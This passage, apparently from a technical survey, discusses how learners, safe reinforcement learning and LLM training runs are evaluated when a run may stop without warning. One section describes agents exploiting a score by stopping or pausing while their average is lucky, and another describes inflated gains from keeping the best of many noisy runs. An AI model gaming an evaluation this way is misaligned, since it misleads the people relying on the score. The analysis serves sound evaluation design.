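Any method of removing T weakens the guarantee, but part of the loss may be due to the method and not to the missing information. To separate the two, we need the best possible guarantee with and without T. For the two-action game in the section on stops, usually called prediction with two experts, the best guaranteed regret is about 0.399√T when the length is known and 0.653√t when it is not. Applying the doubling trick to the best algorithm for known lengths would give about 1.36√t, so more than half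 of that guaranteed regret is due to the restarts.

Of the two best algorithms, one uses the number of rounds left and the other uses the number already played. Suppose one expert is 20 losses behind the other. An algorithm that Thomas Cover described in the 1960s bets on the trailing expert with the probability that this expert would overtake the leader if the remaining rounds were coin flips. That probability is about 2% with 100 rounds left and 42% with 10,000 left. The algorithm of Harvey and colleagues doesn't use the number of rounds left. It bets nothing on the trailing expert if the lead is more than about 1.31√t, where t is the number of rounds played. With a lead of 20, it bets nothing on the trailing expert after 100 rounds but 44% after 10,000.

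In stochastic gradient descent, not knowing when the run will end can worsen the result by more than a constant factor. This method, used to train most neural networks, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction estimated from random samples. The user normally keeps the last set of parameters. If the end is known, the steps can stay large while the parameters are far from a good solution, then shrink in time to reduce the noise from sampling. A learner that might be stopped at any moment can't time this reduction in step size.

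For convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one, Harvey, Liaw and others proved in 2019 that with the standard step size of 1/√t, the error of the last parameters after T steps can be of order ln T / √T. In the same year, Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli removed the logarithm with a schedule that requires knowing T in advance. Ge, Kakade and others found that knowing T makes a larger difference when fitting a line by least squares. If T is known, cutting the step size by a constant factor at regular intervals brings the error within logarithmic factors of the best possible, but if T is unknown, the error of the last parameters is far above the best possible infinitely often, whatever the step sizes.

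Averaging the parameters from all steps so far avoids much of this problem. Bonnerjee and Ramdas cite classical results for smooth problems with a single, well-defined minimum. With step sizes proportional to t^(−0.6), the distance from the minimum shrinks as t^(−0.3) for the last parameters but as t^(−0.5) for their average. Ignoring constants, these distances are about 0.016 and 0.001 after a million steps. An owner who can't predict when a run will stop should therefore keep a running average as well as the latest parameters.

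### Safe at every interruption

If training stops early, the resulting policy may be dangerous as well as mediocre. Many safe reinforcement learning methods guarantee that the policy meets its safety limits only once training has finished. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proposes an algorithm, RL-SGF, designed to make every intermediate policy safe.

Let C be a policy's expected safety cost minus the permitted limit, so that a policy is safe if C is zero or less. At each update, the algorithm looks for the change d in the policy's parameters that improves the reward most, with a penalty for large changes, subject to the condition

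αh × C + (slope of C) · d + |d|²/(2h) ≤ 0.

Here α and h are positive constants. The middle term predicts how much the change will raise the safety cost, and the last term allows for errors in that prediction. If h is small enough for this allowance to cover the errors, the new policy's safety cost is at most (1 − αh) × C. In one experiment α was 1 and h was 0.5, so an update could use at most half of the remaining margin. A policy with C = −0.2 could rise to −0.1 after one update and −0.05 after two, but never above zero.

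This argument assumes that the agent knows C and its slope, but it has to estimate both by running the current policy for N episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if N is large enough. For small updates to a policy that looks safe, one of their two conditions is roughly

N > 2σ² × ln(1/δ) / ((1 − αh) × C)²,

where σ is the largest total cost an episode can have. Halving the safety margin therefore quadruples the number of episodes. The other condition concerns the slope and becomes stricter as the number of parameters grows.

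In Mestres and colleagues' navigation task, the first condition alone requires about 290,000 episodes per small update at 95% confidence, even for a policy with the largest possible safety margin. The experiment used 100, and with only 10, fewer than 0.4% of the policies were unsafe, which they take as a sign that their bounds are conservative.

These probabilities apply to a single update, but the owner needs every update before the stop to be safe. For 1,500 updates and a total failure probability of 5%, the first condition requires about three times as many episodes per update. If the number of updates is unknown, the owner can again give update i a share of the total failure probability proportional to 1/i², which raises the factor to about five by update 1,500.

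Mestres and colleagues compared RL-SGF with two other methods on a task of steering a simulated robot around obstacles. Like RL-SGF, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each update. The other, a primal-dual method, subtracts a penalty for safety costs and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The table gives the percentage of policies during training whose estimated cost met the safety limit, and the average return near the end of training, where higher is better.

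| Method | Freely moving robot: safe policies | Return | Wheeled robot: safe policies | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, initial weight 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Primal-dual, initial weight 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

The freely moving robot started with a safe policy, as the guarantee requires. The wheeled robot usually started with an unsafe one, and both RL-SGF and CPO soon made it safe.

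A policy counts as safe here if its average cost over many episodes stays within the limit, so a safe policy can still crash in some episodes. Mestres and colleagues state that, as the discount factor approaches 1, meeting the limit keeps the chance of avoiding a collision above 1 − βT, where T is the length of an episode. For the freely moving robot, β was 0.01 and an episode had 50 steps, so this lower bound is only 50%. For the wheeled robot, β was 0.05, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

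RL-SGF also has a weaker convergence guarantee than usual. It approaches a policy where no small change can improve the reward without breaking the safety limit, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere. With a fixed number of episodes per update, it only gets within some distance of such a policy. More episodes per update reduce that distance but make each update slower.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, make a stricter demand, which also covers a stop in the middle of an episode. Their algorithm starts from a trusted policy, such as the rules that already control the cooling in a data centre. At every step h of every episode, the agent's total cost so far must be at most

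(1 + λ) × (the trusted policy's cost so far) + h × b,

where λ and b set how much extra cost the owner will accept. If the trusted policy would have cost 40 by step 10, then λ = 0.1 and b = 0.2 allow the agent 46. This applies from the first episode and with certainty, not just on average or with high probability.

The agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it can't observe what the trusted policy would have cost. It therefore limits how far its actions may differ from those the trusted policy would take in the same state. To calculate this limit, it needs to know in advance how sharply costs and future states can respond to a change in action, and how quickly the trusted policy recovers from a disturbance. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's reward approaches the best that their method can achieve within these limits. The best policy without the limits may earn more, and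 if the owner makes λ and b stricter, the agent may have to forgo more reward, however long it learns.

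## Scoring a learner by what it achieves in the time it has

People often choose a learner by testing the candidates on a few tasks, plotting their learning curves and picking the one that looks best. If nobody knows when the real run will stop, it isn't obvious which part of the curve should count.

### Four ways to summarise a curve

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe two agents whose curves cross. The quick agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and never improves. The slow agent explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1 per step. The table applies the usual summaries to both, treating the quick agent as earning 0.9 from the first step.

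| Summary | Quick agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score at step 50 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Score at step 100 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Steps needed to score 0.8 | 1 | 81 |
| Steps needed to score 0.95 | never gets there | 81 |
| Average score over 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Average score over 1,000 steps | 0.9 | 0.936 |
| Final plateau | 0.9 | 1 |

The score at a fixed budget, the budget needed for a fixed score and the average score can each favour either agent, depending on the number the evaluator picks. Only the plateau doesn't depend on such a choice, but it ignores time. It is the experimental counterpart of a limit guarantee, but weaker, because a flat curve doesn't prove that learning is over. For example, the pump agent's policy stayed the same for 200 worn days before it improved.

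*COCO* (2016), which describes how to assess optimisation algorithms, favours fixed targets because the results are easy to interpret. An algorithm that reaches the target in half the steps is twice as fast, but a score twice as high may mean very little. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), however, points out that a fixed budget always gives a well-defined result, since every real computation has a limited budget. A fixed target gives no number for an agent that never reaches it. Partly for this reason, *STEMGym* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for agents that operate electron microscopes, uses the area under the curve as its main score.

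The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates this area by joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines and adding up the areas below them. Dividing the total by the length of the run gives the average score. If the best possible score is 1, the average regret per step is 1 minus the average score.

If the stopping moment τ is unknown but equally likely to be any step up to 1,000, the area under the curve divided by 1,000 is the expected score at the stop. The slow agent is then better, with 0.936 against 0.9. But someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of τ may think a stop between steps 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The expected score is then the curve's average over a logarithmic axis, and the slow agent's falls to about 0.49. So choosing a linear or logarithmic axis also means assuming something about when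 the run will stop.

A single number also hides the shape of the learning curve. After 640 steps, both agents have an average score of exactly 0.9, although one stopped improving long ago and the other is now ahead. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on evaluating Atari agents, warns that the area under the curve doesn't reveal when an agent's performance collapses late in training. An owner whose run ended after such a collapse would have a bad policy despite the good average. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend publishing learning curves with any summary, and even showing every run.

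### Rankings that change with the budget

Learning curves cross often enough to have misled researchers. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared seven older algorithms on Atari games with a budget of 100,000 interactions. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. A 2016 algorithm with a dueling network had a median score of 0.23. Three later algorithms, C51, QRDQN and IQN, scored between 0.05 and 0.09. These learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average, and methods of this type had been the best when trained on 200 million frames.

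Many researchers had assumed that the algorithm that was best with plentiful data would also be the right baseline for a small budget. One newer method was reported to improve on a baseline chosen this way by 82%, but Korkmaz found that its improvement over the 2016 algorithm was only 11%. The result depends somewhat on how scores are combined across games. By the mean score instead of the median, C51 was slightly ahead of the dueling network (0.31 against 0.29), a difference within the margin of error.

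Korkmaz explains such reversals with a known result for agents that describe situations by d features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable regret over K episodes is

d√K + √d × I × K,

where I measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning, and the second is a loss that more experience can't remove. With 10 features and I = 0.01, this sum is lower than with 100 features and a perfect representation until about 8 million episodes. A simple model is therefore the better choice for a short run and the worse one for a long run, and its final performance gives no hint of this.

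Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, suggest postponing the choice of budget. For every pair of optimisation algorithms and every budget of interest, they estimate the probability that one is ahead of the other on a random problem. They discard an algorithm only if some rival beats it at every budget. This test would keep both the quick and slow agents but discard an agent that always earned 0.1. Once the owner has even rough probabilities for when the run will stop, they can weight the budgets accordingly and choose among the remaining agents.

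This method counts only which algorithm is ahead, so a rare disaster counts no more than a narrow loss. It also assumes that an algorithm returns the best solution it has found so far, so its curve can never fall. But a reinforcement learner's policy can get worse, and its owner can go back to the best earlier policy only if they know which one it was.

### Four students and an unknown bell

So far, the agents have all taken one action per step. But if a run stops at a certain clock time, a fast agent may take thousands of actions before then and a slow one only a few. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo (2010) asks how to score agents fairly when runs end this way and the agents can choose how long to wait before each action but don't know τ.

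He gives the example of students who sit a test on an unfamiliar subject. They work on one exercise at a time and see their mark, 0 or 1, before they get the next. The test ends without warning after half an hour.

| Student | Exercises done | Total marks | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1/100 |

Student 4 answers very quickly but at random. Student 3 is slow but finds the right method almost immediately. Ranking the students by total marks gives the order 4, 2, 1, 3, and ranking them by average mark gives the reverse.

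Hernández-Orallo sets several conditions for a good score. A longer test should make the score more reliable. The expected score of an agent that acts at random should not depend on how fast it acts or how long the test lasts. Agents shouldn't be able to gain by timing their actions cleverly.

### The trouble with totals and discounts

Another of his examples shows that total reward fails the condition on random agents. A robot has three buttons, and a ball alternates between two cells. Pressing button 1 when the ball is in the first cell, or button 2 when it is in the second, earns 0.1. Any other press earns nothing. One robot always presses button 1, three times a second. It is right half the time and earns 4.5 in 30 seconds. Another presses random buttons ten times a second. It is right only a third of the time but earns 10 in the same time.

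At the slower speed, even a robot that had fully learned the game would score lower than the random one, since 90 correct presses earn a reward of only 9. Measuring reward per second doesn't change the ranking, because all the agents have the same amount of time.

Discounting keeps the score from growing without limit, but it gives most of the weight to the first actions. With γ = 0.9, more than 90% of the weight falls on the first 22 actions, which a robot that presses ten times a second completes in 2.2 seconds. An agent also needs these actions for exploring. Hernández-Orallo objects to examiners using discounting to score agents, but not to agents using it internally to make decisions, as Q-learning does.

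Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a discount factor by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. This moves the discounting into the environment. For example, if the available reward halves with each action, the first ten actions account for 99.9% of the total. Since rewards are never negative, a longer test still raises the expected score of an agent that has learned nothing.

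### Environments in which guessing earns nothing

Hernández-Orallo's first remedy is to use balanced environments. In a balanced environment, every reward lies between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts at random at a constant rate has an expected total reward of zero, whatever its speed and whenever the test ends.

We can balance the button game by giving 1 for a correct press and −1/2 for a wrong one. Random pressing then earns 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0 on average, and always pressing button 1 earns 0.25 per press.

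An unbalanced test can give a misleading score, as one of the microscope tasks shows. The task is to find and measure platinum particles, but about 85% of the image tiles contain none. A program that scanned the sample row by row and reported "no particle" by default scored 0.908 out of 1, which is little evidence of its ability. Programs with a trained image analyser did much better at finding crystal defects, but they scored zero here because the analyser, which had never seen platinum in training, took the particles for anomalies.

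Even in a balanced game, a fast robot can collect a higher total than one that chooses better. In the balanced button game, the robot that always presses button 1 collects 22.5 in 30 seconds. A robot that presses ten times a second and is right 40% of the time, barely better than chance, collects 30. Dividing each total by the number of actions removes the advantage of speed. The first robot then averages 0.25 per action and the second 0.1.

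### How to rest on one's laurels

The average also has a weakness, because an agent can stop acting while it is ahead. Suppose each action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that knows nothing can act at random, as fast as possible, until its average is above zero, and then do nothing for the rest of the test. Half of such agents stop after one action with a perfect average of 1, and one in eight stops after three actions with an average of 1/3. Within 1,000 actions, more than 97% have stopped with an average above zero.

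If the test lasts long enough, such an agent's expected score is about 0.57. An agent that doesn't use this trick would have to be right 79% of the time to match it. The best possible stopping rule scores slightly higher, at 0.58 according to Hernández-Orallo. Keeping τ secret doesn't prevent the trick, because the agent needs only its own average. The same statistical problem arises when the owner ends a comparison as soon as a confidence interval excludes zero.

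An agent therefore needs feedback to gain by stopping while it is ahead. In the microscope tasks, an agent that stops early keeps its last score for the rest of the budget, but it receives no reward during the task and can't tell whether its current answer is a lucky one. Reinforcement learning can't withhold the reward in this way, because the agent learns from it.

### An average that forgets

Hernández-Orallo's second remedy is to make early luck lose its value while the agent does nothing. Suppose the agent has completed n actions by time τ, the last of them at time t. The score is the average of the first n* rewards, where

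n* = n × t/τ, rounded down.

The score is zero if n* is zero. For an agent that keeps working, t is close to τ and almost every action counts toward its average. An agent that acts every ten seconds loses at most one action from that average.

An agent that earns −1, 1 and 1 in the first second and then stops scores 1/3 if the test ends at that moment. If the test ends just afterwards, only two actions count and the score is 0. After two seconds only the first action counts and the score is −1, and after more than three seconds the score stays at 0. If an agent stops the first time its average is positive, its average before the last action was zero or below, so dropping just that action takes its score to zero or below.

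The paper proves that, in balanced environments, no agent that eventually stops for good can keep a positive score as τ grows without bound. It also proves that the score of an agent that acts at random at a constant rate goes to zero, whatever rule it uses for stopping.

Both guarantees hold only in the limit, so they may not hold in a short run. If an agent performs 1,000 actions in the first second and then stops, at least one of those actions still counts until τ reaches 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If the agent was lucky from the start, its score can stay positive for much of that time.

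Agents can also still gain by pausing. Hernández-Orallo shows that an agent benefits from waiting as long as its current score is higher than the score it can expect after its next action. Suppose an agent's first 100 actions took ten seconds and went unusually well. It can pause for another ten seconds, and the first 50 will still count. No timing rule is best in every balanced environment, however, so an agent that pauses at the wrong moments will lower its score. He concludes that the examiner has to accept timing as part of the behaviour being tested. In balanced environments, this average has eleven of the twelve properties he wants from a score, lacking only resistance to clever timing.

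The new average can also penalise an honest agent for thinking, just as it would penalise another agent for resting. In some tasks each decision takes longer than the one before, because there is more history to consider. If every action takes as long as all the previous ones combined, and the run stops just before an action is complete, only about half of the agent's work counts.

### Intelligence with and without a clock

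The scoring problem came out of attempts to define intelligence in a way that applies to machines. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's expected total reward, summed over all environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The agent interacts with each environment forever and can take any amount of time to choose each action.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that adding resource limits is "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits need no mention if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure rewards agents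 for learning from little data but not for thinking quickly.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, reply that a system which can produce a reasonable action quickly, and a better one if it has more time, seems more adaptable than one that needs a long time to produce anything. Without a clock, a program that tried every possibility in turn could also count as highly intelligent. And nobody can administer a test that lasts forever. They propose an anytime intelligence test, which the examiner can stop at any moment and which should become more accurate the longer it runs:

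1. The test begins with very simple environments and a time slot of one microsecond.
2. In each round, the agent enters a balanced environment it hasn't seen before. Its score for the round is its average reward when the slot ends.
3. A positive score R raises the complexity of the next environment by a fraction R/2, and a negative score lowers it in the same way.
4. Each slot is 50% longer than the last.
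5. Whenever the examiner stops the test, the result is the average score over all rounds so far.

The third rule prevents agents from collecting high marks on easy environments by failing on purpose in between. A perfect score of 1 makes the next environment 50% more complex. To return to the original complexity, the agent has to score −2/3, so its average over the two rounds is only 1/6.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start with a slot of one microsecond because the examiner may know nothing about the agent's speed. This greatly lowers the scores of slow agents in tests of realistic length. Suppose a person needs one second per action. The slots lengthen as the test goes on, but they reach one second only after 35 rounds, and the person scores zero in all of these because there is no time to act. These rounds pass quickly, and half an hour is enough for 50 rounds in total. But the zeros count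 toward the average, so even a perfect score in the other 15 rounds would give the person only 15/50 = 0.3. After 49 days, half of the rounds would still be zeros.

A program that can act within a microsecond does not have this handicap. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that the test therefore measures speed as well as ability if it stops early, but for a person, stopping after weeks can still be early. They note that an examiner who knows roughly how fast the agent is can start with longer slots. This removes most of the problem, but the test is then no longer the same for everyone.

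### Score against expenditure

The same questions now arise for AI agents whose results keep improving as users give them more resources. In July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a taxonomy of ways to summarise how an agent's score depends on the resources it uses, which can be money, time or the amount of text the model processes. The taxonomy includes the score at a fixed level of resources, the resources needed to reach a fixed score, and the score at a "practical plateau", where more resources hardly help. When there is no plateau, METR suggests reporting the slope instead, such as the gain from each doubling of resources.

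If a user can say how much each improvement in the score is worth, another option is to subtract the cost of each budget from the worth of the score the agent reaches with it. The agent's value is then its highest net benefit at any budget. This works for a user who chooses when to stop, but one whose run may be cut off can't count on reaching the best budget.

Some of the measures compare agents with people. One is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. Like the quick and slow agents, the agent and the person have a crossing point, and METR judged that on most tasks at the time, AI agents did better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones. If an agent is better than people at every budget, the horizon is infinite.

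METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, estimated this number for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to conclude that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models work on the problem, with up to $10,000 per run. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively. The table shows how their horizons depend on the assumed cost of human work.

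| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon varies by a factor of about 100 across the costs that METR considers plausible enough to test, and the order of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. METR still finds the measure useful for comparing models, because the order is the same at the other two costs.

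Luck distorts these curves too. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if none of them is better. When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. Keeping the best of many noisy results has much the same effect as stopping at a lucky moment, as the random student did.

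### One long run is not many short ones

An evaluator can measure how score changes with expenditure by recording the score at several points along one long run, or by carrying out separate runs with different budgets. METR warns that the results are comparable only if the agent's behaviour depends on the past alone and not on what it expects to happen later. An agent that expects to work for a week may spend the first day exploring, while one that expects to work for a day has to produce something by the evening. The score after one day of the long run then doesn't show what a one-day run would have achieved.

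METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice. In simple cases it can be very large. For example, the agent in the previous section set its step size for a million updates and had learned almost nothing after 1,000. Someone who saw only that run would conclude that 1,000 updates are nearly useless.

METR recommends that evaluators tell people and agents their budget and how they will be scored. This is clearly right for an agent that will know its budget in real use, and the evaluator then needs a separate run for each budget. Wurth and colleagues similarly treat an optimisation algorithm that adapts to its planned length as a different algorithm for each length. But if the real run may end without warning, telling the agent its budget gives it information it won't have in real use, so the test will overstate how well prepared it is. Since a run cut short is the beginning of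 a longer one, the evaluator should instead withhold the budget and read the score for each budget off a single long run.

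## Language models: cutting off a training run or a chain of reasoning

A reinforcement-learning run for a large language model can occupy dozens of processors for weeks, and it may lose them before it finishes. Once the model is in use, someone can also cut off its reasoning on a single question.

### A learning curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, look for a formula that predicts the rest of a training run from its beginning. Their models solve maths problems and receive a reward when an automatic check accepts the answer. The score R is the average share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The amount of computation, C, is in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. They fit the curve

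R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before training, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as C grows. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around M. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped, so it is called a sigmoid.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Its longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 52 days on 80 GPUs. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of this run and extrapolated it to the end, and the later scores closely followed the prediction.

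This test was easier than it sounds. With the fitted values (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and a midpoint of about 10,900), the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the forecast covered a rise of at most about 0.03. The same is true of the shorter runs, where a fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 8,000. The method works well once a run is past its steep part, but someone whose run is cut off while performance is still rising steeply has less evidence to rely on.

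The curve is still useful for a run that may be cut short, because the learning rate stays constant after a brief warm-up and so doesn't depend on when the run is due to end. The score after 20,000 GPU-hours of a long run is therefore a fair guide to what a run stopped at that point would achieve.

### Speed and ceiling

In this formula, a training recipe with a higher A produces a better model at the end of a very long run, while one with a higher B or a lower M brings the model close to its ceiling sooner.

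The largest single improvement in the ceiling came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. During training, one program generates answers and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same word. The 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch. Other choices, such as how to average the training loss over responses and how to normalise the rewards, mostly changed how fast training approached the ceiling.

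This division isn't clean. In their summary, Khatri and colleagues say that the order of the training problems and the way the two programs take turns hardly affect the ceiling, but elsewhere they report that both raised it. The effect of a choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. They combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed one setting at a time. Going back to the lower precision now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt a larger one. Adding up the gains from separate experiments would therefore overstate the ceiling of the whole recipe.

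### Two recipes that cross

Suppose two recipes start from a score of 0.30. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.55, a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.61, a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.425 | 0.378 |
| 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.424 |
| 5,000 | 0.540 | 0.494 |
| 12,000 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| 30,000 | 0.550 | 0.582 |
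| 100,000 | 0.550 | 0.601 |

Y leads X by less than 0.01 for the first 430 GPU-hours. X then leads until just after 12,000 GPU-hours, when Y overtakes it. X's lead peaks at about 0.08, and Y's never exceeds 0.06.

In the ScaleRL training recipe, raising the limit on the model's output from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem raised the fitted performance ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also moved the curve's midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. If both versions start at 0.30, the fitted curves give 0.54 for the shorter limit and 0.36 for the longer one after 5,000 GPU-hours. The longer limit gives better performance only after about 34,000 GPU-hours.

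### Is it right to raise the ceiling first?

Khatri and colleagues advise designers to choose whatever raises A first, and only then to improve the speed. They want the best performance at large scale, and their advice makes sense for a laboratory that is sure it will keep its processors for the whole run. In the example, such a laboratory should choose Y for any run longer than about 12,000 GPU-hours.

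If the budget may be withdrawn, 12,000 GPU-hours is too low a threshold for choosing Y. If the run has the same small risk of ending in every GPU-hour, we can weight each score by the chance that the run stops at that point, as in the earlier section on random stops. X then has the higher expected score unless the average run lasts more than about 21,000 GPU-hours. Even at that average, 43% of runs would end before Y catches up.

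The crossing point is also uncertain. Khatri and colleagues estimate from three repeated runs that the margin of error for A is about 0.02. If A is really 0.57 for X and 0.59 for Y, with the other values unchanged, the curves cross at about 40,000 GPU-hours. If the errors go the other way, the curves cross at about 6,400. An owner with a budget of 20,000 GPU-hours can't tell from these fits which recipe to use.

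In many of the experiments, the better option improved both the ceiling and the speed. A larger model had a ceiling of 0.71 and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the training computation. When the two aims conflict, an owner who fears an early stop should compare the options' scores at the budgets they are likely to get and treat the ceiling as secondary.

### A fitted ceiling is not a limit theorem

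The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes endless experience and gives no rate of convergence. The sigmoid gives a score for every budget, but nobody has proved that a real run must follow it. Even if the estimate of A were exact, it would be the level at which one recipe stops improving, which may be far below the best possible policy's score.

The estimate of A depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run and got a ceiling of 1.0 when they left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases, and since the scores levelled off near 0.65, it was clearly the better choice for this run. But their procedure for fitting the sigmoid considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have predicted that a model would solve nearly every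 problem.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, which has no ceiling because every doubling of computation adds the same amount to the score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on maths problems and once on maths and programming problems, and both curves fitted the data almost perfectly. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run levelled off, as the sigmoid had predicted. Forecasts for maths problems were more reliable than those for programming and planning.

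The two laws are hard to tell apart because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Around its midpoint, recipe X gains about 0.087 per doubling. Someone who saw only that part and extended it as a straight line would predict a score of 0.74 at 12,000 GPU-hours, but the true score is 0.548. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which also uses a log-linear law, describes it as a local approximation and cautions against taking it as evidence of unlimited improvement.

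Some of the ceilings Cheng and colleagues obtained show how little can be learned from an early fit. On one set of maths problems, the best-fitting ceiling for the maths-only run was A = 1, the highest value the procedure allowed. On a programming benchmark, fitting the mixed run's scores against GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.485, while fitting the same scores against training steps gave 0.380. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such values describe the shape of the fitted curve and don't establish how good the model can become.

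The scores of game-playing agents may also be hard to extrapolate. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games and found that the average reward per game extrapolated badly, while an Elo rating worked better. They calculated the rating, as in chess, from how often one agent outscored another on the same game instances. When they extrapolated to 100 times the computation used for the fit, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games. An agent with an 80-point advantage would win about 61% of comparisons.

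The curves from Zheng and colleagues also differ from Khatri's in that they predict how well a run performs if it ends on schedule. The researchers reduced the learning rate to zero over each run, so every point on a curve comes from a run planned for exactly that budget. A longer run stopped at the same point could do worse.

### Jumps, reversals and declines

A sigmoid rises smoothly and never falls, but the score in a real run can jump suddenly or fall. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses how a model learns problems of increasing difficulty. If the training problems cover every level of difficulty, success on easier ones helps the model solve slightly harder ones, and the score rises steadily. If the levels have a large gap between them, the score stays flat for a long time and then jumps. A sigmoid fitted during the flat period would put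 the ceiling far too low.

The ranking of two options can also change more than once. In one of the games that Zheng and colleagues used, a larger model was ahead of a smaller one at 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. They suspect that the agents were giving up fighting enemies while they learned to enter a dungeon, which was more rewarding. This change needed no extra capacity, and the smaller model had the advantage of seeing more of the game for the same computation. Because of such effects, they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

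Performance can also get worse as a run continues. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares a more detailed reward with the usual one for correct answers. With the usual reward, scores on many benchmarks rose early in training, then levelled off or declined. In the ScaleRL study, Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were reaching the length limit. They recommend watching this percentage as a warning sign.

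If a run stops too soon, it may be possible to estimate what further training would have produced. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the scores that two saved versions of a model assign to each possible next token and extends the change in a straight line. If a token's score was 1.0 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 200, the estimate for step 300 is 2.0. The method needs no further training. Over four benchmarks, the extrapolated model averaged 46.7% correct, compared with 44.8% for the trained model. The gain is useful, but it means the extrapolation didn't reproduce what training would have done.

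### One attempt or a thousand

The best moment to stop depends on how people will use the model. If they ask for one answer, the model should be judged by the chance that a single attempt is right. But if they can generate many answers and check them, for example by running a program against tests, it should be judged by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but lower the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that training on maths raised a model's single-attempt success rate on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the share it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%. The drop was two problems out of 30. The original model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once,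 so the drop could be chance. On another task, training raised both measures.

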